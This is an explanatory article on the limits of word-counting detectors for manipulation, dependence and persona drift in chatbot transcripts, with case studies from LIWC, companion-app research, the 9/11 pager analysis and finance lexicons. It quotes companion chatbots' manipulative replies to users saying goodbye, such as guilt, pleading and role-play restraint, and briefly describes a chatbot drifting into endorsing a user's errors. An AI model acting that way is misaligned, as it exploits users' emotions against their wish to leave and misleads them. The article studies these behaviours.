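# Validity problems in lexicon-based detection of manipulation in chat transcripts

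## What does a word-counting detector do with a chat transcript?

Lexicon-based detection uses a program to find behaviour in text by counting words and phrases from a lexicon, a fixed list sorted into categories. Psychologists have studied essays and recorded speech this way for decades, and researchers and auditors have more recently applied the method to conversations between people and chatbots. Some look for manipulation, meaning influence through deception, pressure or the exploitation of weakness rather than through reasons the person could accept, though definitions differ between studies. Others look for dependence, a reliance on a chatbot so strong that functioning without it becomes difficult or distressing, or for persona drift, a change during a conversation in the character or manner the chatbot presents.

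Psychologists use the word "construct" for what a researcher wants to measure, such as a user's dependence, as distinct from the score used to measure it. A reader can see in a transcript that a user typed "need" and "alone", but can only infer that the user is dependent. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after, and judging it requires knowing how the program turns the text into a score.

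### From words to percentages

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), the most widely used commercial lexicon in psychology, consists of a dictionary and the program that applies it. The current version, LIWC-22, has about 12,000 entries in more than 100 categories. An entry can be a word, a word stem, an emoticon or a short phrase. Some categories are grammatical, such as articles or pronouns, and others have psychological names, such as anger or affiliation.

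*The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007* (Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues, 2007) describes how an earlier version of the program counts words. The program looks up each word of a text in its dictionary and adds one to every category the matching entry belongs to. "Cried" adds one to each of five categories: sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past-tense verbs. An asterisk marks a stem, so "hungr*" matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". The program then divides each tally by the total number of words to get the category score, which is the percentage of the text's words that belong to that category. In the worked example in LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words scores 5.0 per cent for positive emotion and 1.0 per cent for affiliation.

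Because one word can belong to several categories, the scores do not add up to 100. Word order mostly doesn't affect them. "I am not happy" adds one to the count for positive emotion and one to the count for negations, but neither score shows that "not" modifies "happy".

LIWC's developers concede that the instrument is crude. They give the example of "mad", which it counts as an anger word although a person can be mad for someone or mad as a hatter. They argue that other words compensate for such errors, since a writer in a good mood will usually use several other positive words and few other angry ones. That argument is reasonable for an essay but much weaker for a chat message of a dozen words, where "mad" may be the only emotional word. The developers themselves advise some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words, and a great many chat messages are shorter than that.

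### The four summary variables

LIWC-22 also produces four composite scores, which tend to attract people who study persuasion because the scores' names resemble what they want to measure. The program combines several category scores, standardises the result and converts it to a percentile between 1 and 99. A Clout score of 80 therefore shows where the text falls relative to a norm, not that 80 per cent of its words were confident. LIWC's developers describe the four scores as follows.

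- Analytical Thinking draws on several categories of function words (articles, pronouns, prepositions and the like). High scores go with formal, logical and hierarchical language, low scores with more intuitive and personal language.
- Clout stands for the social status, confidence or leadership that people display. It came out of studies of people interacting with one another, in which those of higher standing tended to say "you" more and "me" less.
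- Authenticity began as a measure of honesty, from experiments that induced people to tell the truth or to lie. The developers now think it has less to do with deception than with self-monitoring: prepared speeches score low and spontaneous talk between close friends scores high.
- Emotional Tone puts positive and negative words on one scale, with numbers below 50 leaning negative.

The developers of LIWC-22 call the exact formulas for its four summary measures proprietary and have not published them, though they say users can compute the measures from the underlying research articles. An auditor could use those articles to rebuild something like a Clout score, but could not trace which words affected LIWC-22's own score. The program leaves some of the four measures blank for very short texts, and Analytical Thinking is also unavailable to users who load their own dictionary.

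People repeat the variables' names more readily than the caveats attached to them. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI persuasion in dialogue, uses all four variables to build profiles of users, and describes Authenticity as how honest, personal and self-revealing the language appears. LIWC's developers have backed away from the "honest" part of that description. Someone who took a chatbot's low Authenticity score as a sign of deceit would be relying on the same interpretation.

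### What chatbot researchers use it for

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of careful use of LIWC. Participants looked for an embassy on a map of an imaginary city with help from NAVI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. NAVI was warm and encouraging with 155 participants and curt with 157, but the route was the same for both groups. The researchers combined each participant's messages into one text and NAVI's replies to that participant into another, then ran LIWC on all 624 texts. These are real chatbot logs, although the task was short and tightly scripted.

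They wanted to know whether users picked up the chatbot's way of talking, so for each of 37 categories they computed a rank correlation between the user's score and NAVI's score in the same conversation. Testing 37 categories at the 5 per cent level would produce about two "significant" results by chance even if no relation existed, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. This procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/37, the second with 0.05 × 2/37 and so on. It accepts the last result that falls under its limit and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false results among those accepted at or below 5 per cent, given some conditions on how the tests relate to each other. After the correction, 15 of the 37 categories were still significant in the whole dataset, as were 13 among users of the direct chatbot and 7 among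 users of the friendly one. Insight words, certainty words and a few other categories had raw p-values under 0.05 in the whole dataset but were not significant after the correction.

The strongest correlations in the dataset were for work-related words (0.43) and numbers (0.39). NAVI's script included instructions to walk four blocks and look for a six-storey town hall, and Derner and colleagues accept that shared numbers may reflect the task as much as any convergence between speakers. They say they used LIWC to give a "transparent, replicable description" of the material, not to test accommodation. Word counts are well suited to this modest aim. The friendly NAVI wrote "great" 319 times and the direct one 8 times, which is enough to show that their styles differed.

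The 2026 study appears to have used the 2007 LIWC dictionary, since its category codes, such as "posemo", "cogmech" and "relativ", are from that version. The 2007 dictionary had almost 4,500 entries, less than half as many as the current one. Because the dictionary changes between versions, the term "LIWC score" is ambiguous unless the version is given.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) used LIWC-22 to check whether prompts had given eight conversational agents the intended personalities. The researchers generated 800 response samples and correlated the intended traits with category scores. Pessimistic agents used more negative-emotion and anxiety words. The "rational" agents used many more number words, but not the additional articles and prepositions their prompt had asked for. The prompts contained rules about word choice taken from LIWC categories, so the counts mainly tested whether a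 model had followed those rules, a task well suited to word counting. Detecting manipulation is harder because a manipulative chatbot has no such rules to follow.

### From a count to a flag

All three projects used scores to describe texts. A detector must also produce a flag, which is a decision that a message or conversation shows the behaviour sought. People often write a custom lexicon for this purpose, and LIWC-22 can load it in place of its own.

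Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) published their full lexicon in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They studied teenagers' overreliance on AI companions using Reddit posts about chatbots, not chat logs. The lexicon has 11 groups of terms, including emotional attachment, compulsive use, social isolation, separation anxiety and youth slang. Its entries range from explicit phrases ("can't live without", "prefer AI over people") to everyday words such as "stop", "left" and "partner". Stems can also miss related words. Read literally, "rely*" matches "relying" but not "relied" or "reliance".

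Each post earned points for the distinct terms and distinct groups it matched, with extra points for telling combinations such as attachment together with distress. Posts with 6 or more points passed the filter, while those with 3 to 5 passed only if they contained an especially strong term or one that a similarity measure supported. The filter kept 9,884 of 895,600 posts, about 1.1 per cent. Unlike a LIWC percentage, the score as described does not divide by length, so a long post has more chances to reach 6. The researchers tuned the filter to miss little, and they say a score was a reason to look at a post, not a judgement of overreliance.

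An invented example shows how much the result depends on such settings. Suppose a dependence lexicon has six entries: "addicted", "alone", "depend*", "miss*", "need*" and "only friend". A user writes: "I missed you all day. I need to hear from you before I sleep, or I just lie there alone." Three of the message's 20 words match ("missed", "need" and "alone"), so it scores 15 per cent. (LIWC's standard categories would also give 20 per cent for first-person singular, from the four uses of "I", and 10 per cent for second person.) With a threshold of 5 per cent, the detector flags the message. Now suppose the user wrote 400 words in the whole conversation, with no further matches, and the chatbot wrote 1,600 words with five matches, in phrases like "you're not alone" and "if you need anything".

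| Text scored | Hits | Words | Score | Flag at 5 per cent | Flag on any hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one message | 3 | 20 | 15.0% | Yes | Yes |
| All the user's words | 3 | 400 | 0.75% | No | Yes |
| Both speakers' words | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% | No | Yes |

Every row describes the same user. Scores for single messages are unstable because each hit in a 20-word text moves the score by five percentage points. Scoring whole conversations obscures a short passage that might matter a great deal. Combining the speakers' words fails to distinguish a user who expresses need from a chatbot that offers comfort, and identifying the speaker matters even more when detecting manipulation. The any-hit rule can flag long conversations because of innocent matches. If one word in a thousand is an innocent match, and matches are independent, a 2,000-word conversation has about an 86 per cent chance of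 containing at least one.

Dividing the count by message length can also go wrong. Conversational Featurizer's *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) and Other Lexicons* documents a toolkit that applies such lists to each message separately. For versions up to 1.0.3, it describes the output as a rate per 100 words but gives the formula as (count / length) × (length / 100). The length cancels, so the result is the count divided by 100, whatever the size of the message. A true rate would be (count / length) × 100. A user would have to check the code to see whether the software followed the printed formula.

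Commercial products also flag word patterns. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code included a routine that uses regular expressions, which match patterns of characters, to scan users' prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". The routine appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, interpreted it as a health metric that shows whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. A fairly poor detector may be good enough to track such a trend if its errors stay roughly constant, but judging one user's state of mind requires a more accurate one.

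### How to say whether a detector is any good

To test a detector, researchers compare its flags with labels that they trust more, usually from human readers. Namvarpour and colleagues give a full set of figures for the second stage of their filter, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether a teenager had probably written a post. That is a different question from overreliance, and the figures do not tell us how well the lexicon worked, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector. Their evaluation covered 1,000 posts, and the published rates imply these counts:

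| | Labelled teenager | Labelled not teenager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 230 | 11 | 241 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 678 | 759 |
| Total | 311 | 689 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that show the behaviour (here 311 of 1,000 posts, or 31.1 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged items that show it (230 of 241, or 95.4 per cent). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of items with the behaviour that the detector flags (230 of 311, or 74.0 per cent). Specificity is the share of items without the behaviour that the detector correctly leaves unflagged (678 of 689, or 98.4 per cent). This classifier was rarely wrong when it flagged a post, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have flagged. Precision falls as the behaviour gets rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

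Plain accuracy was 90.8 per cent, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 68.9 per cent on the same posts. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the classifier and the labels were unrelated but kept the same totals, they would agree on 0.311 × 0.241 + 0.689 × 0.759 = 0.598 of the posts. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which gives (0.908 − 0.598) / (1 − 0.598) = 0.77. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the detector that never flags would score. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human readers. These measures are only as reliable as the labels, and nobody verified the ages of the people behind the posts.

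The two main alternatives to lexicons are embedding-based and model-based detectors. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A detector can flag messages whose embeddings are close to those of known examples. A model-based detector is a prompted or fine-tuned language model that classifies messages in context by whether the behaviour is present, as GPT-4o-mini did with the Reddit posts.

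### Why people still count words

The obvious reason to use a word-counting detector is cost. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that dictionary methods take milliseconds on standard hardware, and cites an estimate that GPT-based analysis of the same text takes roughly 10,000 times as many operations. It puts the marginal cost of analysing 100,000 questionnaire responses near zero for dictionary methods and at $500 to $5,000 in fees for a commercial model. Those fees look too high for short texts. The same survey quotes a price of about $0.14 per million tokens (pieces of words) for the model DeepSeek-R1, so $500 would buy some 36,000 tokens for every response. A study of a few thousand chats can probably afford a language model today. Cost matters more to a company that wants to screen every message its users send, and Kim gives this as the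 reason for the choice in Claude Code: pattern matching is "computationally free", while a language model would be costly at that scale.

Transparency and repeatability are better arguments. An auditor can point to the exact words behind a flag, and anyone who runs the same list on the same text will get the same score. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026) counts transparency and interpretability among the strengths of dictionaries, and notes that scores from language models can shift with the prompt and the model version. However, LIWC's four summary variables are not transparent, because their formulas are private, and scores are repeatable only if everyone uses the same edition of the dictionary. Methods that use stored embeddings can also be repeatable. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package for analysing questionnaires,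 is designed to give identical results to any two users with the same embeddings, random seed and software versions. Repeatability is not evidence of validity, and Hunter and Grant's *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective* describes a possible tension between the two in forensic and security work, where LIWC's agreement with human coders is an open question.

A lexicon also helps protect privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers, and a researcher can run a lexicon on a laptop without sending any of this to anyone. This is a strong advantage over commercial models that process text on a company's servers. It is a weaker advantage over open models, which researchers can also run on a local machine, as *semanticfa* notes.

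## Can word choice show manipulation, dependence or a change of persona?

A word count can measure the wrong thing even if it is private, repeatable and needs little compute. This risk is especially high for manipulation, because whether a sentence manipulates someone depends on the speaker's intent, whether the sentence is true and how it affects the reader. Counting single words captures none of these. For example, "This offer ends tonight" has the same words whether it is useful information about a real deadline or a pressure tactic based on a false one.

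### Manipulation in ordinary words

Some of the clearest evidence from chatbots comes from companion apps, which offer artificial friends or partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six commercial apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

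For five of the apps, they judged 37.4 per cent of 1,000 replies manipulative. The rates ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. In another, 1,137 participants read a short exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

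| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after it | Intention to quit (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "Leaving so soon" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Chatbot suffers if abandoned | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
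| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Nothing in it belongs on a list of manipulative words. An auditor could add "one more thing" to the lexicon, but the detector would then also flag a cooking assistant that uses the phrase to mention a forgotten ingredient. The reply keeps users in the conversation because it comes straight after a goodbye, which a count of the reply's words leaves out. Participants who saw both the goodbye and the reply rated this reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, though it did not increase their desire to quit.

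A lexicon would do better at detecting "Please don't leave, I need you!", a line from a reply in which the chatbot acts abandoned. But readers already notice and resent lines like that, so a detector built on blunt emotional words would be most sensitive to the tactics users can most easily spot themselves.

People also disagree about what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic includes replies like "You're leaving already?", which a host might say to any guest. De Freitas and colleagues include it because it plays on emotion when a user has said they want to leave. Someone who thought it merely polite would remove up to 128 of the 374 replies, which could lower the rate to 24.6 per cent. The participants' ratings support the researchers' wider definition, since this tactic also scored higher than the neutral reply on perceived manipulation.

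Intent is harder to establish. De Freitas and colleagues point out that companies profit when users stay, and that the tactics appeared after only four exchanges. On three of the apps, however, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many such characters. A clingy reply might come from a company's design, a user's description of the character or a model's imitation of romantic fiction. Anyone whose definition of manipulation requires intent needs evidence from outside the transcript.

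### Dependence, attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about what counts as dependence. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 51 publications on conversational AI. They cover trust, reliance, attachment, companionship, problematic use and dependence, which Yan treats as different processes. Yan argues that dependence requires impaired control or harm, so frequent or affectionate use is not enough. Only 22 of the publications were first-hand empirical studies, and Yan graded the evidence from 16 of them as lower-leverage and from the other six as moderate. One person made all these judgements and the search was not reproducible, but the results suggest that the field is unsettled.

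Researchers disagree about how strictly to define attachment. *Human-AI attachment* describes a strict definition drawn from research on human relationships. Under this definition, a person is attached to an AI system if they seek it out when upset, show significant distress on separation and consistently find safety or comfort in it. Saying "love you, goodnight" to a chatbot does not meet any of these conditions.

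Others prefer to speak of addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, list its core features as salience (the activity takes over a person's attention), tolerance (the person needs more and more of it to be satisfied), impaired control, withdrawal-like distress and functional impairment. They argue that intensive chatbot use can fit this pattern, and give a single patient as an illustration. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, reject "ChatGPT addiction", arguing that there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning.

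Questionnaires don't resolve the dispute. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted many of them from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Some may fail to separate emotional dependence, such as missing a companion, from functional dependence, such as being unable to write an email without help. Others measure strong attachment but include no indicator of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) describes a study that merges attachment and dependence by defining generative AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Even a good correlation between a lexicon and one of these scales would not show which construct the lexicon measured.

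Most of the proposed criteria concern a person's life outside the chat. Treuer and Incze's patient was a 30-year-old software developer who turned to a chatbot for support with her marriage. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she talked less to her husband. She eventually developed psychosis and believed that he was secretly writing the chatbot's messages. The psychiatrists say they cannot establish that the chatbot caused the illness, and that people who are already becoming ill may seek out chatbots. In the early phase she reported a better mood and felt that the chatbot understood her. Her messages may well have sounded satisfied even though their time stamps would have shown her use growing.

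It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and count politeness as attachment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8 per cent answered politely. One told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". A lexicon of affectionate phrases could flag that reply, although the participant was trying to leave.

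### A change of persona

Of the three constructs, persona drift is the most likely to show in word counts, because a chatbot's manner consists partly of its word choice. The friendly and curt versions of the map assistant NAVI differed clearly in how often they wrote "great". But drift is a change, so an auditor needs a baseline for the same chatbot and some reason to think that neither the user nor the subject caused the difference. A chatbot that turns solemn when a user mentions a funeral still has the same persona, and one that talks like a pirate at the user's request has changed much of its vocabulary without drifting in a worrying way.

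A chatbot's character also includes what it will agree to and what it claims about itself. If it begins a conversation by correcting a user's mistakes and ends by endorsing them, but keeps the same cheerful tone throughout, its score for positive emotion might not change.

### How a hit can mislead

Even a well-chosen lexicon entry can match a sentence that does not show the behaviour it is meant to detect. Each invented line in this table contains a term that might reasonably be included in a lexicon of manipulation or dependence.

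| Source of error | Speaker | Line | Listed term | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention instead of use | User | "My husband is gaslighting me about the money." | gaslight* | The user reports manipulation by someone else. |
| Wrong speaker | User | "If you really cared, you'd write the essay." | if you really cared | The user is putting pressure on the chatbot. |
| Negation | User | "I'm not addicted to this, I log in twice a month." | addicted | The user denies dependence. |
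| Quotation | User | "She wrote 'I can't live without you' and then blocked me." | can't live without | The words are another person's. |
| Role-play | Chatbot | "The vampire bars the door. You will never leave me." | never leave me | The user asked for a gothic story. |
| Irony | User | "Another bulleted list. I'd be lost without you." | lost without you | The user is complaining. |
| Warning | Chatbot | "Please don't rely on me for this. Call a friend tonight." | rely* | The chatbot is discouraging dependence. |

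Names of manipulative tactics make particularly poor entries. People who manipulate others seldom announce that they are gaslighting them or sending them on a guilt trip. The people who use these terms tend to be those on the receiving end, or the friends and therapists who are helping them. A list full of such words will mostly find conversations about manipulation, many of them with a user who wants help. (Subject matter causes many other errors, because a listed word can be ordinary vocabulary in a particular field.)

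Some of these problems have partial remedies. An auditor can score the two speakers separately if the transcript labels them. A program can ignore a hit that closely follows "not" or "don't", which correctly excludes "I'm not addicted". But the same rule would discard "There isn't a day when I don't need you", where two negations make the statement of need stronger. Quotation marks help identify quoted words only if users type them, and irony has no reliable marker in text.

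Leaving out all role-play would create another problem. Role-play is common on companion apps, and the restraint tactic in the farewell study takes that form. For example, a character grabs the user's arm to stop them leaving, just after the user has said they are logging off. This is part of a game if the user is still playing and a form of pressure if they are not. At least one participant replied, "Are you threatening me?" A detector would have to use the earlier messages to tell the difference.

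Warnings about dependence can make word counts rank chatbots in the wrong order. If a company trains its model to discourage reliance, the model will write "rely", "depend" and "alone" more often. An auditor who counted those words would rank that model as worse than one that never raised the subject.

### Category names that promise too much

Ready-made categories bring a different difficulty, because their names are easy to mistake for descriptions of what they measure. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) compared supportive replies to people facing abusive comments online, with 604 replies from laypeople, 648 from mental health professionals and 2,400 from four language models. GPT-4o rated every reply for several aspects of empathic listening, and LIWC provided supporting evidence. The study used LIWC's Clout score as a proxy for action-oriented language, and Authenticity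 together with Emotional Tone as a proxy for emotional validation, which means acknowledging a person's feelings.

In a second study, 431 people imagined receiving the abuse and rated some of the replies. The LIWC scores can therefore be checked against two other measures.

| Measure | AI models | Professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (LIWC) | 46.2 | 36.2 | 28.7 |
| Emotional validation, GPT-4o's rating (1–7) | 5.92 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
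| Emotional validation, recipients' rating (1–7) | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Clout (LIWC) | 76.1 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Action orientation, GPT-4o's rating (1–7) | 6.82 | 2.74 | 3.37 |
| Action orientation, recipients' rating (1–7) | 5.22 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

The AI replies scored highest on every measure, but the order of the two human groups varied. The professionals scored well above the laypeople on Authenticity, but recipients rated them significantly lower on emotional validation. The professionals also scored higher on Clout, but GPT-4o rated the laypeople higher on action orientation, and recipients rated the two groups about equally on it. The comparison is rough because recipients saw only 54 different replies, and GPT-4o was the only model whose replies were included. Still, Authenticity and Clout matched the other measures only where the difference between groups was very large, which is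 a weak basis for judging a single message.

The features used to calculate the scores suggest why. Clout tends to rise with "you", which appears in both "You should do nothing" and "You should report him". Bergner and colleagues describe Authenticity as drawing on first-person singular pronouns, present-tense verbs, emotionally expressive words and a conversational style. "I hate people like that" has all of these but doesn't acknowledge the recipient's feelings, while "That would hurt anyone" acknowledges them without a first-person pronoun.

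The meaning of "authenticity" is also unclear for text written by a model. LIWC's developers built the category on human writers and speakers, and now connect it with self-monitoring, on the inference that people talk more personally when they are not guarding their words. Nobody has established such a link for a language model, whose use of "I" may depend on its training or on a line in its instructions. A company could make a chatbot sound more "authentic" by telling it to speak in the first person about its feelings.

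One of the manipulative replies in the farewell study is "I exist solely for you". Like the plea not to leave, it is personal, emotional and in the present tense, all features that Bergner and colleagues associate with Authenticity. A plain statement such as "This app does not store your messages" has almost none of those features, even when it is true. For a chatbot, the safest reading of a high score is that the text resembles unguarded human talk. Whether readers find it sincere is a separate question that an experimenter can ask them directly.

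### When errors wash out

LIWC's makers have a serious reply to complaints about misread words. LIWC rests on decades of research linking word use to psychological states, and those links need not depend on a word's literal meaning. For example, more confident people say "you" more often, though "you" does not mean "confident". On this view, the program can misread many words in context and still produce a useful score, as long as the score rises and falls with the state in question. Their argument about "mad" is similar. Given enough text, they say, a writer's other words will outweigh the occasional mistake.

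A word count can correctly measure the difference between two groups if its errors add the same amount to both groups' average scores. Suppose angry words make up 2 per cent of what angry people write and 1 per cent of what calm people write, and innocent uses such as "mad for her" add half a percentage point to both. The average scores are then 2.5 and 1.5 per cent, and the difference is still one percentage point.

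Treating each word as an independent draw gives the score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the expected share of hits and N is the number of words. For the angry writers, this is 3.5 percentage points in a 20-word message and 0.16 points in a 10,000-word text. A one-point difference is therefore too small to detect in one short message but easy to detect in a long text. It is also easy to detect in a group's average across 500 short messages from different people.

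All this assumes that errors affect both groups equally. If the calm people were taking an anger management course, innocent uses might add 2 points to their score instead of half a point. They would then average 3 per cent and the angry people 2.5 per cent, which is the wrong order. Collecting more text would make this result look more certain, because it reduces the random variation but not the 1.5-point bias from the extra innocent uses.

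Such errors can arise in many ways in chat logs. A cautious chatbot gives more warnings, and role-play is more common on a companion app than on a coding assistant. A group average is reliable only if the groups are similar in these ways or the researcher has measured and corrected for the differences.

Lexicon errors are a bigger problem when flagging a single conversation. Even in a long conversation, the errors are not independent, because one person is discussing a few subjects in their own idiom. Their other words may repeat an error instead of outweighing it. For example, a woman who describes her husband's gaslighting will generally use more than one word from a manipulation lexicon. She may also write "control", "guilt" and "threatened", which would strengthen the false flag.

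### Phrases that need little interpretation

Some lexicon entries are informative without averaging. If a user writes "I can't get through my day without you" to a chatbot in earnest, that is close to direct evidence of dependence, because the user is reporting what the definition requires. It is still a self-report, and some matches could come from users who are joking or playing a part. But the phrase is far stronger evidence than "need" or "alone", and an auditor who finds it has good reason to read the whole conversation.

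De Freitas and colleagues used a word list to measure how often people say goodbye to chatbots, but they identified manipulation in the apps' replies by reading them. They searched real logs for 60 farewell expressions, including "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and report high accuracy. A word list suits the search for goodbyes because people usually use one of a few phrases, so finding the phrase is nearly the same as finding a goodbye.

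Explicit statements of dependence fall somewhere between the two cases. A list limited to them should produce fewer false flags than one that includes "need", but it will miss dependent users who never say so outright. The absence of such statements is weak evidence that a user could manage without the chatbot, because someone who can reach it at any hour has little reason to write about being without it.

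## How does the subject of a conversation distort word counts?

Programmers "kill" processes and install "dependencies", and neither word is evidence of their state of mind. This mismatch between a lexicon and a subject's ordinary vocabulary is a domain-vocabulary confound. It distorts word counts more than a misread joke does because it recurs in nearly every conversation on the subject. A researcher comparing groups, months or chatbots can therefore mistake a difference in subject for a difference in behaviour. The best-documented cases come from pager messages and company reports, but the mechanism is not specific to those texts.

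### Anger on September 11

In 2009 WikiLeaks published more than 500,000 text messages sent to American pagers on September 11, 2001 (Medical Xpress, 2010). Three psychologists at the University of Mainz, Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff, used LIWC to trace emotions through the day in messages to more than 85,000 pagers. Their analysis covered 20 hours, starting two hours before the first attack (Association for Psychological Science, *Anger trumped terror on 9/11*). For each half hour they calculated the average percentage of words expressing sadness, anxiety and anger. They concluded in a 2010 article, quoted in *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, that people did not react primarily with sadness, recovered quickly from outbursts of anxiety and "steadily became angrier".

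Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University, wanted to search the same messages for signs of courage. She opened them in Excel, which shows them line by line, and saw one message repeated thousands of times. It was an automated request to reboot a machine, and it included the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC counted as anger (Association for Psychological Science, *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*).

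In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) found 16,624 anger words in 280,074 text messages. Of these, 5,974 (35.9 per cent) came from near-identical reboot messages to a single pager. The first arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving an average of 46 every five minutes. Total traffic began to fall in the afternoon, so the pager's share of all messages kept growing after its rate levelled off. By the last five minutes, about one message in six was going to that pager.

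The growing share of reboot messages produced most of the trend. The correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message was 0.84 with the reboot messages and 0.20 without them. Back and colleagues had noticed many technical codes in the data and tried to deal with them by counting only words in the LIWC dictionary, but "critical" is in the dictionary, so it was still counted. The filter may even have made the problem worse, because removing the codes from a reboot message makes "critical" a larger share of the remaining words.

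Part of the original result remained without the reboot messages. Pury still found 0.039 anger words per message after the first attack, about twice the earlier figure of 0.019. After that jump, anger had almost no linear relationship with time (a correlation of 0.08, not significant). Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011), in *Automatic or the people?*, accepted the correction within days. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes them as saying the error had distorted their findings for anger but not for sadness or anxiety. They also pointed out that both analyses found a strong increase after the first attack.

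*Dirty*, a passage on messy data in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, slightly overstates the result when it says that removing the pager's messages completely eliminates the apparent increase in anger. Removing them eliminated the steady climb but not the jump. The jump may also be partly an artifact, because Pury removed the messages to only one pager, and other automatic alerts may have become more frequent after the attacks. Her letter dealt only with anger, so the claim that sadness and anxiety were unaffected rests on the original team's own account.

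### Negative words in company reports

The pager error came from one word in one repeated message, but a general lexicon can also misread much of a field's everyday vocabulary. Loughran and McDonald (2011) showed this for finance in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* They counted the negative words of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, developed for psychology and sociology, in 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. By their classification, 73.8 per cent of the hits were words that are not typically negative in finance. "Tax", "costs" and "capital" were among the most frequent of these. "Board" usually referred to a board of directors, and "vice" to a vice-president.

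Diction, another general lexicon, has the same problem. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) judged that about 83 per cent of its optimistic hits and 70 per cent of its pessimistic hits in annual reports were probably errors. "Not" and "no" alone made up over 45 per cent of the pessimistic hits.

These errors matter more when they are concentrated in one industry. Every company writes about taxes, so counting "tax" as negative mostly adds random variation, which makes real relationships harder to detect. But mining companies use "mine" far more than others do. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, that word made up over a quarter of the negative hits. "Cancer" similarly inflates the negative counts of drug companies, and "crude" those of oil companies. A researcher who found that "negative" reports coincided with low share prices might only have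 found that mining shares were doing badly.

Loughran and McDonald then built a list for finance. They looked at every word that occurred in at least 5 per cent of the reports and considered how companies were most likely to use it. Their list has 2,337 negative words, about half of which are also on the Harvard list, to which they had added inflected forms. The rest include "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement".

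They tested both lists against events outside the text, including share returns in the four days from the filing date and lawsuits alleging accounting fraud. They also tried giving less weight to words found in most reports. The table gives their test statistics. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are significant at the 5 per cent level.

| What the score was compared with | Harvard list | Finance list |
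|---|---|---|
| Share returns, plain percentages | −1.35 | −2.64 |
| Share returns, weighted words | −3.16 | −3.11 |
| Fraud lawsuits, plain percentages | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| Fraud lawsuits, weighted words | 1.56 | 2.85 |

With plain percentages, the finance list showed a relationship with returns that the Harvard list did not. Weighting removed that advantage for returns, though not for fraud. Loughran and McDonald still recommend their own list because the Harvard words can act as proxies for industry. The practical gain was small in any case, because models that included either list and several other variables explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in returns.

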